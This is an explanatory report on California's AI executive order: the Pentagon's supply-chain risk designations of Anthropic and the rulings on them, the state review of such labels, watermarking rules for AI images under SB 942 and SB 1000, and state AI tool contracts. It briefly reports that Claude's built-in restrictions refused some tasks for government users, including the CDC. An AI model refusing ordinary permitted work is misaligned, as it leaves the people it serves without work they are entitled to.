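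Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly defends the Pentagon by arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty for commanders when it keeps control over lawful uses of a system they depend on. That is a good reason to choose a different supplier, which everyone agreed the Pentagon could do, but a weaker reason to label the company a security risk. The court cases were largely about whether the law allowed that label.

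### The two laws Hegseth used

Hegseth relied on two overlapping federal statutes that differ in important ways. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes the newer one, and the district court describes the older one.

| | 10 U.S.C. section 3252 | 41 U.S.C. section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
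| Who can use it | The head of the Pentagon | The head of a federal agency |
| Risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology that the law covers |
| What it allows | Excluding a supplier from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | Excluding a supplier from an agency's contracts and from subcontracts for its work |
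| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | To committees of Congress | To the supplier, with a chance to respond, though an urgent threat can delay this |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the section 3252 designation covered all of Anthropic's products and services that met the legal definition, not only Claude. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, called the designation unprecedented.

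Under both laws, a designation binds the federal government and the companies that work on the affected contracts. In practice, according to MeriTalk, this stops defense contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts. Neither law covers purchases by a state. A software company that works for both the Pentagon and California could therefore remove Claude from its military work and keep using it on a state website. But a state body with its own Pentagon contract, such as a university laboratory, would have to comply when working on that contract.

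Hegseth's post went much further. Read literally, it would have required that software company to stop doing business with Anthropic altogether, including in its work for California. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this and did not try to defend it in court.

### How two courts reached opposite results

Anthropic sued over both designations on March 9. In the Northern California case, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that stopped the government from carrying out the section 3252 designation and the instructions in the two posts. The Pentagon could still lawfully switch to other AI companies. Newsom signed his order four days after the injunction, when the only ruling so far had favored Anthropic.

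On April 8, the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington refused to pause the section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

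On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She noted that the government's records contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The whole written justification was a four-page memo in which Michael complained that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that they were "very close". Lin also found it odd that Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security only days before he declared it a threat.

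She also found that the designation broke section 3252. She read the law as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code, and said a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. The Pentagon had not shown that it considered milder measures. Its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

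The Pentagon's explanation also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it had no access to Claude once the model was running on Pentagon systems. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers could do that, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. She also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. Anthropic lost on one main claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

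On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's section 4713 designation by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined. CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains their reading in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The two judges took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, neither word requires a bad motive, so a company's actions can make it a risk whatever its reasons.

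The majority pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The disagreement over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. At the May hearing, Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

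The majority rejected the free speech claim because of the timing of events, and Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes its reasoning at length. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and acted only after he refused the contract term. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterward.

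Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote section 4713 to deal with "nefarious actors" who use deception. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. She had told Anthropic's side at the hearing that she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She did not decide the free speech question because she thought the statute settled the case.

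Both rulings can be right on the statutes. Section 3252 requires an "adversary" and section 4713 refers to "any person", so the same conduct might fall under one and not the other. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on free speech, because they explain the same events differently. This is partly because the courts assigned the burden of proof differently. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial factor, Lin required the government to prove that it would have done the same anyway, while the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

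The majority's timeline is good evidence that the Pentagon could tolerate Anthropic's general views on AI. It is weaker evidence about the final week, when Amodei refused the term and publicly criticized it at almost the same time. The ban on all business with Anthropic, which Lin was also reviewing, fits retaliation better than a contract dispute, since the Pentagon could have changed suppliers without a ban.

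The evidence about built-in restrictions is also weaker than it sounds. Lin's ruling describes one case of refused requests, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare in the Pentagon's version were only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice Congress required. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had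 in mind.

The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch, which is a small number to predict from. Meanwhile, the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude under section 4713, even though Lin had struck down the other designation.

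### Reading Part 2 step by step

The state CISO must review any "new" designation of a company as a supply-chain risk. This most naturally means a designation made after March 30, 2026, which would exclude the one that apparently prompted Part 2. If the Pentagon designated Anthropic again to replace the decision that Lin struck down, that would presumably count as new. It is less clear whether the old designation would count if a higher court revived it.

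The CISO might be able to examine the original designation as one of the "other federal procurement changes" that Part 2 mentions, but could only recommend a response.

Part 2 is not limited to AI companies, American companies or a particular statute. But Akin Gump describes it as covering AI suppliers and defines supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage a national security system, which is close to the wording of section 3252. If the CISO adopted this definition, the review would miss designations under section 4713, under which the Pentagon has done better in court. The order's wording is broad enough to cover designations under both sections. It might even cover a social media post like Hegseth's, which came four days before the formal designation and immediately alarmed Anthropic's customers.

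**What makes a designation "improper".** The word, which the order leaves undefined, could reasonably mean at least three things:

- **Unlawful.** The CISO would ask whether the federal agency had followed the statute and the Constitution. In Anthropic's case, this would currently make one designation improper and the other proper, although both concern the same company and the same dispute.
- **Unsupported.** The CISO would ask whether the evidence showed a real security risk. A designation could be lawful and still fail this test, because judges defer to the government on national security.
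- **Irrelevant to California.** The CISO would ask whether the risk affected anything the state does. A quarrel about autonomous weapons has little to do with a chatbot that explains unemployment benefits.

The second reading suits the CISO best, because a security officer is better placed to assess evidence about software than to settle a constitutional question on which federal judges disagree. The third reading would be the most useful to state buyers, but it stretches the word's meaning, since a designation can be proper for the Pentagon and still not matter to California.

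The review has no deadline, so the CISO could wait for the courts to rule. But Lin's final ruling came almost six months after the designation, and a department whose bids closed in two weeks would have to decide on its own.

If the CISO finds a designation improper, departments would get guidance to help them "easily procure" from the company. That guidance could not exempt the company from competitive bidding, and a GenAI product would still need the state's usual risk assessment. If the CISO finds the designation proper, Part 2 contains no instructions for what follows. Departments would not have to stop buying from the company, though many would probably take the finding as a warning, and they might take a long delay by the CISO the same way.

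### Can the CISO judge a risk without the secret evidence?

The answer depends on why the federal government designated the company. In Anthropic's case, the CISO could have learned a lot from the court's public docket, where the government filed its entire record. But Anthropic saw the supporting documents only after it sued, and section 3252 lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses in some cases. The CISO could ask federal officials for a briefing, but a governor's order doesn't oblige them to give one.

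Suppose a federal agency designates a maker of office routers a supply-chain risk because classified intelligence suggests that a foreign government can control the routers remotely. The CISO could inspect a router, monitor its traffic and question the manufacturer, but might still miss a flaw that stays hidden until someone activates it. State offices would use the routers much as federal offices do, so the danger would apply to them too. The CISO would have no sound basis for calling this designation improper.

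The dispute with Anthropic was different because the Pentagon's main complaint was about contract terms for military work. The CISO could see without secret evidence that California has no use for autonomous weapons. Surveillance is less clear-cut, since state police and prisons might want uses that Anthropic's terms forbid, but a department could check the terms before buying the product.

The CISO would still need to check how the state runs Claude, because Lin's finding that Anthropic could not reach or change the model applied to the version on Pentagon systems. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect what Anthropic considers harmful activity as it happens, and sometimes intervene. A state health department using that version could run into the same kind of refusals as the CDC. Those refusals are little evidence of sabotage, since Anthropic worked with the CDC and other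 companies to fix the problem, but a department that relied on Claude in an outbreak would want to know about them.

Earlier federal reviews could help the CISO assess a supply-chain risk label. FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services, authorized Claude in June 2025, including at its "High" level. The CISO could compare that review with the later designation of Anthropic and ask what had changed. Lin found no security problem in the record that would explain the change.

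A careful CISO might therefore say that the published reasons do not justify a change in what California buys, which would be easier to defend than a finding that no risk exists. Part 2 does not require the CISO to publish the reasons for the finding, but doing so would help. The governor can remove the CISO at will and has often clashed with Trump, so without those reasons outsiders could suspect that the finding was political.

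### What Part 2 adds

California's purchasing decisions were already legally separate from the federal government's, and the state has its own agreement to use Claude. But Ropes & Gray writes that Part 2 effectively lets California separate its decisions from federal ones. Akin Gump describes the state as continuing to buy "notwithstanding federal restrictions", which could suggest that those restrictions would otherwise apply to California.

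A federal supply-chain risk label can make buyers more cautious than the label requires. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with fears and doubts after the government's actions in February and March. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, an article by lawyers in Law360, suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, although the designation covered only certain federal work. A state purchasing officer could easily be just as cautious, because buying from a company that the Pentagon calls a security risk could be hard to explain if something later went wrong, while choosing another supplier is unlikely to get anyone into trouble.

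Guidance from DGS and CDT would give that officer something to rely on. It could also help the department if a losing competitor protested the award by arguing that a designated company was not a "responsible" bidder. The department could answer that the state's security chief had reviewed the designation and rejected it. That would not settle the protest, but it would be better than having no state assessment to cite.

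The guidance would have less effect on cautious suppliers. If a contractor that worked for both California and the Pentagon removed Claude from all its products to keep things simple, Part 2 would not let the state make it put Claude back. The department could only look for another contractor or specify what it wanted in the next invitation to bid.

**Purchases with federal money.** Problems are most likely when a department buys AI with a federal grant. Federal grants pay for much of the cost of running unemployment benefits, for example, so a department might use one to buy a benefits chatbot. A designation under either statute restricts federal contracts and their subcontracts, so it would not automatically restrict what a state buys with a grant. But grants have their own conditions, and Congress already prohibits recipients from spending federal grant money on certain equipment from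 Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers.

If a grant had a similar condition about designated AI companies, guidance under Part 2 could not remove it. The federal agency might refuse to pay for the chatbot or demand its money back. The department could use state funds instead, if it had them. Any guidance from DGS and CDT should tell departments to check a grant's terms first, since they could otherwise rely on the words "easily procure" and buy something the grant won't cover.

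It is unclear whether the CISO has reviewed any designation under Part 2 or whether DGS and CDT have issued guidance. Part 2 does not require the CISO to announce a review or publish its result, so a finding that a designation was proper might never become public. Guidance would be easier to notice because it would have to reach purchasing staff across the state government to be useful.

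## How are state agencies meant to label AI-made images and video?

State agencies already have to disclose when generative AI made or substantially altered something they publish. In Part 5, Newsom told CDT to issue guidance on how to mark images and video, possibly with hidden marks that only software can read. The guidance was due on July 28, 2026, but CDT does not appear to have published it. Any guidance written by then would now need revising, because two months after the deadline the Legislature rewrote the law that Part 5 cites.

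### What Part 5 covers

The Governor of California asked for best practices on watermarking "AI-generated or significantly manipulated images or video". "Significantly manipulated" probably means manipulated with AI, but it could also cover a photo that a designer altered by hand. The order doesn't define "significantly", though adding patients to a photo of a clinic's waiting room would probably count and brightening the sky above the building presumably wouldn't.

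Part 5 leaves out text and audio. A practical reason to leave out text is that people can easily rewrite, shorten or translate it until its AI origins are hard to detect, as Route Fifty's *AI and the new rules of digital trust* (2026) explains. A technical study for the European Commission (2026) on marking AI content also covers only images and video. Leaving out audio is harder to explain, because the law that Part 5 cites covers it. Part 5 would not apply if a department used an AI copy of an official's voice for recorded evacuation calls. An AI-made Spanish voice-over on a real video would be a borderline case.

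These gaps matter less because an older state rule is broader. *Artificial Intelligence Introduction*, the chapter of the State Administrative Manual that CDT issued in February 2025, requires a disclosure on "all content created or substantially altered by GenAI". It includes sample wording for images, audio, video and text. The rule applies even to state bodies outside the governor's control. The disclosure is mandatory, whereas Part 5 only calls for best practices.

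For content about government services, the manual requires the disclaimer to come before people see or use the content. Counsel Stack's *California § 11549.66* (2024) reproduces a similar law on GenAI messages about benefits. A video can meet the manual's requirement by opening with a notice, but people see a picture and its label at the same time.

A press officer could easily miss this rule because it is in a section called "Privacy for GenAI". The California Department of Technology's *Summary of Changes to the State Administrative Manual* describes that section only as protecting data privacy and security. The rule also doesn't specify how big a label should be, how long it should stay on screen or whether a file needs a hidden mark. Guidance under Part 5 could usefully answer those questions.

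Some AI images are prohibited even with a label. The California Department of General Services' *Acceptable Use of GenAI* (2026) bars departments under the governor from using GenAI for deepfakes or impersonation to harm people. Staff also may not label GenAI content as their own work.

### The law that Part 5 cites

The California Legislature passed the *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) as Senate Bill 942. The original text applied to any "covered provider", meaning the maker of a GenAI system that was open to the public in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. Part 5 cites two sections of the act.

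Section 22757.2 required each provider to offer a free AI detection tool. People could upload or link to an image, video or sound recording and find out whether that provider's system had made or altered it. The tool also had to show any data it found about the system, but not personal information about the user. A provider's tool did not have to recognize content from another company's system.

**Section 22757.3** required two kinds of disclosure. Providers had to offer users a visible label identifying the content as AI-generated, though users could decline it. They also had to put a hidden disclosure in every image, video or recording that their system created. It had to contain, or link to, four facts:

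- the provider's name
- the name and version number of the AI system
- the time and date when the system created or altered the content
- a unique identifier

Both kinds of disclosure had to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. A provider that broke the law could owe $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Only government lawyers such as the Attorney General can sue, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

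The act was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but Assembly Bill 853 delayed it to August 2. The Part 5 guidance was therefore due five days before the law it was supposed to follow took effect. The delay gave companies more time and matched the start of similar rules in the European Union, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026).

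AB 853 also set rules for other companies. From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must show users the origin data attached to content, and sites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer ones that fail to add hidden disclosures. From January 1, 2028, makers of new cameras and phones for sale in California must include a way to mark what the devices record. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the plan is for AI developers to disclose that content is "fake", device makers to disclose that it is "real", and platforms to show this information to users.

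### What "in line with" could mean for a department

The act applies to companies that make AI systems, so a department doesn't break it by publishing an unlabeled AI picture. Part 5 calls for guidance "in line with" the act, which could reasonably mean that departments should keep the marks AI companies add. Under that reading, staff would choose a tool that adds hidden disclosures, leave them in place, and check the finished file with the company's free tool before publishing it.

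CDT could also ask departments to make their own labels as clear and durable as the ones in the act. This is realistic for visible labels but harder for hidden ones, because a communications office usually can't add a durable hidden mark unless its software does so.

Some tools may not add a hidden mark. On August 3, the day after the act took effect, neither Meta nor Google answered Piedmont Exedra's questions about whether they were complying. The act also applies only to "publicly accessible" systems, so it may not cover a tool that a company sells only to businesses and governments. CDT could advise departments to require hidden marks in the contract when they buy such a tool.

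A department that let the public make pictures with its own AI system might count as a provider, although it is unclear whether "person" in the law includes a state agency. A benefits chatbot that only writes text would not raise this problem, because the disclosure duties don't apply to text.

### How SB 1000 changed the law

The original section 22757.3 was still in force on September 7, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*. Its duties had applied for less than two months when Newsom signed Senate Bill 1000 on September 30, which took effect immediately. The table compares the old text with the new text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces.

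| | When Newsom signed the order | After SB 1000 | What it means for guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Makers of public GenAI systems with over a million monthly users | Makers of any public GenAI system, apart from some exemptions | More of the tools that departments use should add hidden marks |
| Visible label | Provider must offer one | No such duty | Departments may have to add their own |
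| Hidden disclosure | Four facts | The same facts, plus whether AI created or altered the content | A visible label should match the hidden one |
| Small edits | No definition | A list of "minor modifications" that don't need a disclosure | CDT could use the list to define "significantly manipulated" |
| Checking tool | Provider's own AI detection tool | A "disclosure verification tool", which another company may run | Instructions on checking files may need updating |

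The loss of the visible label matters most. If CDT had told departments in July to turn on the label in their AI software, they might now be unable to comply, because software companies can remove that feature. A department could also argue that a hidden mark is enough, since the sections that Part 5 cites no longer mention visible labels. That would be a poor result, because few people are likely to check hidden data. The State Administrative Manual would still require a disclosure, but not explicitly on the picture itself.

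Newsom cited the law's section numbers without specifying a version, so it is also unclear which version CDT should follow. The current text is the sensible choice, since AI companies now have to design their products to comply with it.

SB 1000 includes a finding that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust, which may be why the Legislature dropped the visible option. A department could create such a conflict by labeling a real photo "AI-generated" after only retouching it with AI, because the hidden data would describe the photo as altered. The state's sample wording, that AI generated the content "in whole or in part", avoids the contradiction but doesn't tell viewers which part is real.

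The list of minor modifications includes changes to brightness or color, sharpening, resizing, cropping and changing file format. The list would give staff a simple threshold. But cropping can mislead people as badly as AI can, for example by removing the only burned house from a picture of a street, so CDT shouldn't treat everything on the list as harmless.

A June analysis for the California State Assembly described some of SB 1000's changes as "various minor adjustments" and noted that the bill removed the definitions of "latent" and "manifest", the act's words for hidden and visible. The final law still requires a "latent disclosure" but no longer defines it. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) more accurately says that SB 1000 "significantly reshapes" the state's rules.

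CDT could have anticipated these changes, since SB 1000 was already before the Legislature when the guidance was due, and Morgan Lewis warned on August 3 that the bill might remove the visible label option. That would have been a good reason to wait, though CDT doesn't appear to have publicly given this or any other explanation.

### How the marks work

**A visible label** is text or a symbol on the picture itself. An editor adds it before exporting the file, and viewers need no special software to read it. A note in the caption of a social media post is weaker, because someone who downloads the picture doesn't get the caption with it.

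**Signed metadata** is a record attached to a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organizations. The act requires hidden disclosures to fit widely recognized industry standards but doesn't name one. Maxwell (2026), in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*, gives C2PA's tools as an example of how people can check the data. The system works in four steps:

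1. The AI tool writes a record of what it made, when, and with which version of its software.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint of the content. Changing even one pixel would give a different hash.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret digital key and attaches them to the file.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If both are correct, the viewer knows who signed the record and that the content hasn't changed since.

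If someone then edits the picture in software that supports C2PA, the software adds a second signed record that refers to the first, so the file builds up a history. Other software may drop the record or leave one that no longer matches the picture. A valid signature proves that a particular company or person signed the record, not that the record is true.

**A pixel watermark** is a pattern of changes to the picture that are too small to see. The AI tool adds the pattern when it makes the image, and a detector later checks for it. Because the pattern can hold only a small amount of data, the act allows it to carry an identifier that leads to the full record on a website.

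A simplified example shows why this kind of mark can survive some editing. Suppose the tool makes each pixel one step brighter or darker, on a scale of 0 to 255, following a secret pattern. The detector adds up how well all the pixels match the pattern. In a picture with a million pixels, the watermark adds 1,000,000 to the total. If the picture's own brightness typically varies by 50 steps, that variation adds random noise of about 50,000. The watermark is 20 times as strong as the noise, so the detector is very unlikely to miss it, even if editing weakens the mark somewhat.

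Cropping the picture to a quarter of its size reduces the watermark to 250,000 and the noise to 25,000, a ratio of 10. If compression then removes four-fifths of each change, the ratio falls to 2. About one in 44 pictures with no watermark would score that high by chance, so the result would no longer be reliable. Real watermarks are more sophisticated, but they also become harder to detect as edits accumulate.

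### What survives editing and reposting

In tests from 2025 and 2026, watermark survival depended heavily on the watermark, the edit and the platform, so no single survival rate applies to all cases.

Signed metadata is the easiest to lose. Cropping or compressing a picture in software that doesn't support the standard usually breaks it, and a screenshot never includes it. When journalists posted marked AI videos on large social platforms in 2025, most of them removed the metadata or didn't show it to viewers.

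Good pixel watermarks usually survive moderate cropping, resizing and ordinary compression, including what platforms apply to uploads. They do worse when several edits are combined, and much worse when someone tries to remove them, for instance by having another AI model redraw the picture. Visible labels survive compression and reposting if they are large enough to read, but anyone can crop out a label in the corner.

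Someone could also use a hidden mark to discredit a genuine photo by making a tiny change with an AI tool and then pointing to the resulting watermark as evidence that the photo is fake. SB 1000 reduces this risk a little because companies no longer have to mark minor modifications.

A watermark that survives is still of little use to someone who doesn't know where to check it. The IPTC (2026), which maintains a standard for photo metadata, notes that fact checkers have to upload an image by hand to each AI company's system. It expects a new European code of practice to let outsiders build automated tools that work even after someone strips the metadata. SB 1000 lets companies share a verification tool but doesn't require them to.

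Marks are useful because AI images are hard to spot by eye. At an August 3 press conference about the act, covered by Piedmont Exedra, Eddan Katz of Encypher, a company that helps verify digital content, described a shift from trying to detect AI in the content to checking whether a record exists. Checking is more reliable when there is a record, but as Route Fifty points out, the absence of a watermark doesn't prove that something is genuine.

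### A wildfire safety video

Suppose a state department makes a one-minute video on protecting homes from wildfire. Most of it is real footage of a firefighter clearing a yard. Staff use an AI tool to create a 12-second scene of embers landing on a roof, because filming a real one would be dangerous. The AI company adds signed metadata and a pixel watermark to the scene.

An editor then trims the scene, joins it to the real footage, adds captions and exports the video. If the editing software supports C2PA, the new file can carry a signed record showing that one scene came from an AI tool. Otherwise, the record is probably lost before the department posts the video. The pixel watermark should still be in the 12 seconds of embers, but not in the rest of the video.

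The editor also adds a notice at the start that AI made one scene, and labels that scene as it plays. The table shows what is likely to remain after that.

| Stage | Visible label | Signed metadata | Pixel watermark | What a viewer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished file | Present | Present if the editing software supports it | Present in the ember scene | Which scene AI made |
| On social media in December 2026 | Present | Often removed or not shown | Probably still detectable | The same, from the label |
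| On a large platform from January 2027 | Present | Should remain if it was in the upload | Probably still detectable | The same, and the name of the AI tool if the metadata is intact |
| After a stranger records the screen, crops the video and reposts it | Possibly gone | Gone | Uncertain | Possibly nothing |

The change in January comes from AB 853 and AB 2713, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 1000. According to the text of AB 2713 in CalMatters (2026), platforms with more than two million monthly users must tell viewers whether content has origin data and which AI system or camera produced it. As far as technically feasible, they may not knowingly remove this data from content that people upload or download.

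But platforms don't have to do anything with data that doesn't fit a widely adopted standard, so an AI company's private pixel watermark may not lead to a notice on the platform. If the department's editing software dropped the signed metadata, the new law would not restore it. CDT's most useful advice might be to choose editing software that keeps the metadata and to check the exported file before posting it.

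The Governor of California described one of the new protections as "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark". That description is too broad if it refers to AB 2713, which restricts only large platforms, so the stranger who cropped out the department's label would not have violated it.

A viewer who suspected the reposted video was fake could upload it to the AI company's checking tool, if they guessed the right company. The tool might show that AI had made or altered the video, and the viewer could easily conclude that the firefighter and the safety advice were fake too. A specific label, such as "AI made the ember scene; the advice is from state firefighters", would help prevent this, but only for people who saw the original.

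The department also has to worry about videos made by others, such as a scammer who uses an AI model that adds no marks to make a false evacuation notice with the department's logo. Senator Josh Becker's office says in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* that AI makes it easier for scammers to fabricate convincing images and videos. If the public got used to seeing labels on the state's AI videos, some people might take the missing label as a sign that the false notice was real.

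The department could counter this by signing its genuine videos with C2PA, so that journalists and platforms could confirm where they came from. In an emergency, that may be more useful than labeling a few seconds of AI footage. But Part 5 asks only for guidance on marking AI-made or manipulated content, so CDT would have to go beyond it to recommend signing real footage.

### Has CDT issued the guidance?

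CDT does not appear to have published guidance on watermarking. In late June 2026, about a month before the deadline, the department's list of changes to the State Administrative Manual had no entry on the subject.

CDT may have sent the guidance to departments without publishing it. Parts 1 and 3 ask for recommendations to the governor, but Part 5 requires CDT to "issue" guidance for departments, which it could do by email or on an internal website. However, a department's photographers, designers and outside contractors would need to know about the guidance, so it would do little good if few of them could find it.

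The guidance under Part 5 doesn't by itself bind companies that operate GenAI in California. Even a design firm that makes videos for the state would have to follow it only if its contract required it to. Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI* (2026) told clients that the order directs agencies to take actions that will bind such companies, but that isn't true of Part 5.

CDT could build on existing work. In November 2024, NIST, the federal standards agency, published an overview of watermarking and other ways to track the origin of content. CDT could combine the state's sample wording with SB 1000's list of minor edits and a short procedure for checking files before release. Until it does, a department that makes a wildfire video has sample wording for an on-screen label but no published state advice on keeping the hidden marks intact.

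## Which AI tools has the state given its employees and the public?

State employees can use Claude, ChatGPT and the state's own assistant, Poppy, if their departments pay for them. Members of the public can sign up to test AskCA, a chatbot that helps people find government services. All four tools fit the tasks that Newsom set in Part 4 of the order, although work on most of them began before he signed it. Three of the six tasks have no known public result.

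| Task | What Newsom asked for by July 28, 2026 | What has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| a. Employee tools | Access to vetted GenAI tools for general use | Shared contracts for Claude (June) and ChatGPT (December); Poppy statewide (July) |
| b. Good practice | Use of the State Technology Council and the AI Community of Practice to share it | No public result found |
| c. State Digital Strategy | An update on how GenAI could improve transparency, performance and services | No public result found |
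| d. Public tool | A pilot app or website organized by life event | AskCA, introduced in September |
| e. Training | More training on new technology, with companies and nonprofits | Free training from Anthropic, but no figures on growth |
| f. Data minimization | A published toolkit, and help for some departments in using it | No public result found |

### Buying office tools without a CDT review

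Departments could buy AI before N-5-26. *Options for Acquiring GenAI Productivity Tools* (July 2025), from the California Department of Technology (CDT), gave them several ways to get off-the-shelf products. In June 2026, CDT added statewide discounts it had negotiated and a simpler procedure called PS-033.

The procedure, set out in the California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process*, covers tools for general office work such as drafting, summarizing, translating and scheduling. CDT agrees prices and terms with each supplier in advance, in what it calls SITeS contracts. A department under the governor then takes four steps:

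1. Staff read the supplier's contract and CDT's instructions for using it.
2. The department completes a GenAI risk assessment, using either the full form or the short one for office tools.
3. If the risk is low, the department keeps the form in its own files and can go ahead. If the risk is moderate or high, it sends the form to CDT and waits for recommendations.
4. The department orders the tool on Form 20A, which goes to CDT's procurement office.

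The third step is looser than the state's usual rules. Departments no longer send CDT their low-risk forms, and they must consult CDT on a moderate-risk purchase only if CDT asks. They must still consult it on high-risk purchases.

This should please Kim, who complained that minor uses of AI wait for months. But it also means CDT knows less about what departments are doing. Form 20A shows that a department bought Claude, but not why the department considered its plans low-risk.

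The risk of a general assistant depends on what people type into it. Suppose a department buys licenses so that staff can shorten policy memos, and a few weeks later someone pastes in 50 complaint letters with names and medical details. That use is high-risk under the state's rules, but CDT has no form to compare it with, so the department would have to notice the change itself.

Cities, counties and state bodies outside the governor's control can use the same contracts and get the state's discount. CDT encourages them to assess the risks first, but they don't have to follow the state's safeguards.

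### How CDT chose the suppliers

CDT began looking for suppliers on December 12, 2025, before Newsom signed N-5-26 on March 30, 2026. It issued an invitation to negotiate, which lets the state discuss prices and terms with bidders instead of choosing among fixed offers. BidPulsar's *Invitation to Negotiate (ITN)* (2025), a copy of the state's notice, gives January 20, 2026, as the first deadline. CDT extended the deadline several times, finally to March 31.

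The state wanted "prenegotiated discounts" and products built around common office needs, according to BidPulsar's *Statewide IT Shared Services for Enterprise GenAI Tools, Services and Productivity Solutions* (2025). Starbridge (2025), a company that tracks public tenders, adds that bidders had to meet requirements for security and data location. They also had to show that customers already used their product, which would favor established companies over new ones. CDT expected the contracts to last three years, with two optional one-year extensions.

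The California Department of Technology (CDT) advertises six suppliers and six products in its online catalogue, the *CDT Procurement Exchange*. CDT labels the products "approved" but warns on the same page that a listing is not approval to buy, so a hurried purchasing officer could easily misunderstand the label. It is unclear how many companies bid or how CDT scored them.

CDT bases the contracts on Newsom's order on government efficiency, *Executive Order N-30-25* (2025). PS-033 cites that order and the 2023 order on GenAI, but not N-5-26. The contracts carry out the first task of Part 4, but CDT would probably have signed them anyway.

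### Claude at half price

Newsom announced the agreement with Anthropic on June 29, 2026. On the same day, the California Department of Technology opened the shared contracts to departments through its *New Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contracts* (2026). Anthropic was then still fighting its federal supply-chain risk designation in court.

State departments pay half the normal price for each Claude user and get free staff training and technical help from Anthropic's developers (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership, providing Anthropic tools to state agencies*, 2026). Cities and counties can buy Claude at the same discount. Anthropic offers US governments 40% off (Constantin, *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*, 2026), so California seems to have negotiated a better price, unless the two discounts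 apply to different charges.

Some agencies were already using Claude:

- **CDT and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services** use it to find security flaws in state software, decide which are most urgent and fix them.
- **The Department of Motor Vehicles** uses it to improve customer service and shorten waits.
- **The Department of Health Care Services** uses it for internal work on Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes.

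Six weeks later, the California Governor's Office's *California's latest efficiency wins include access to life-saving heat tools* (2026) listed the same three uses. It included no count of employees using Claude and no evidence that waits at the Department of Motor Vehicles had become shorter. In the same update, the governor's office reported that 15,000 taxpayers had used a new filing tool and that a hiring pilot had cut screening and interviewing time by 75%. The office published those favorable figures, so it may not have had any for Claude yet.

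Every state department can buy Claude, and employees get it only if their department does, although the update describes it as available to all state employees.

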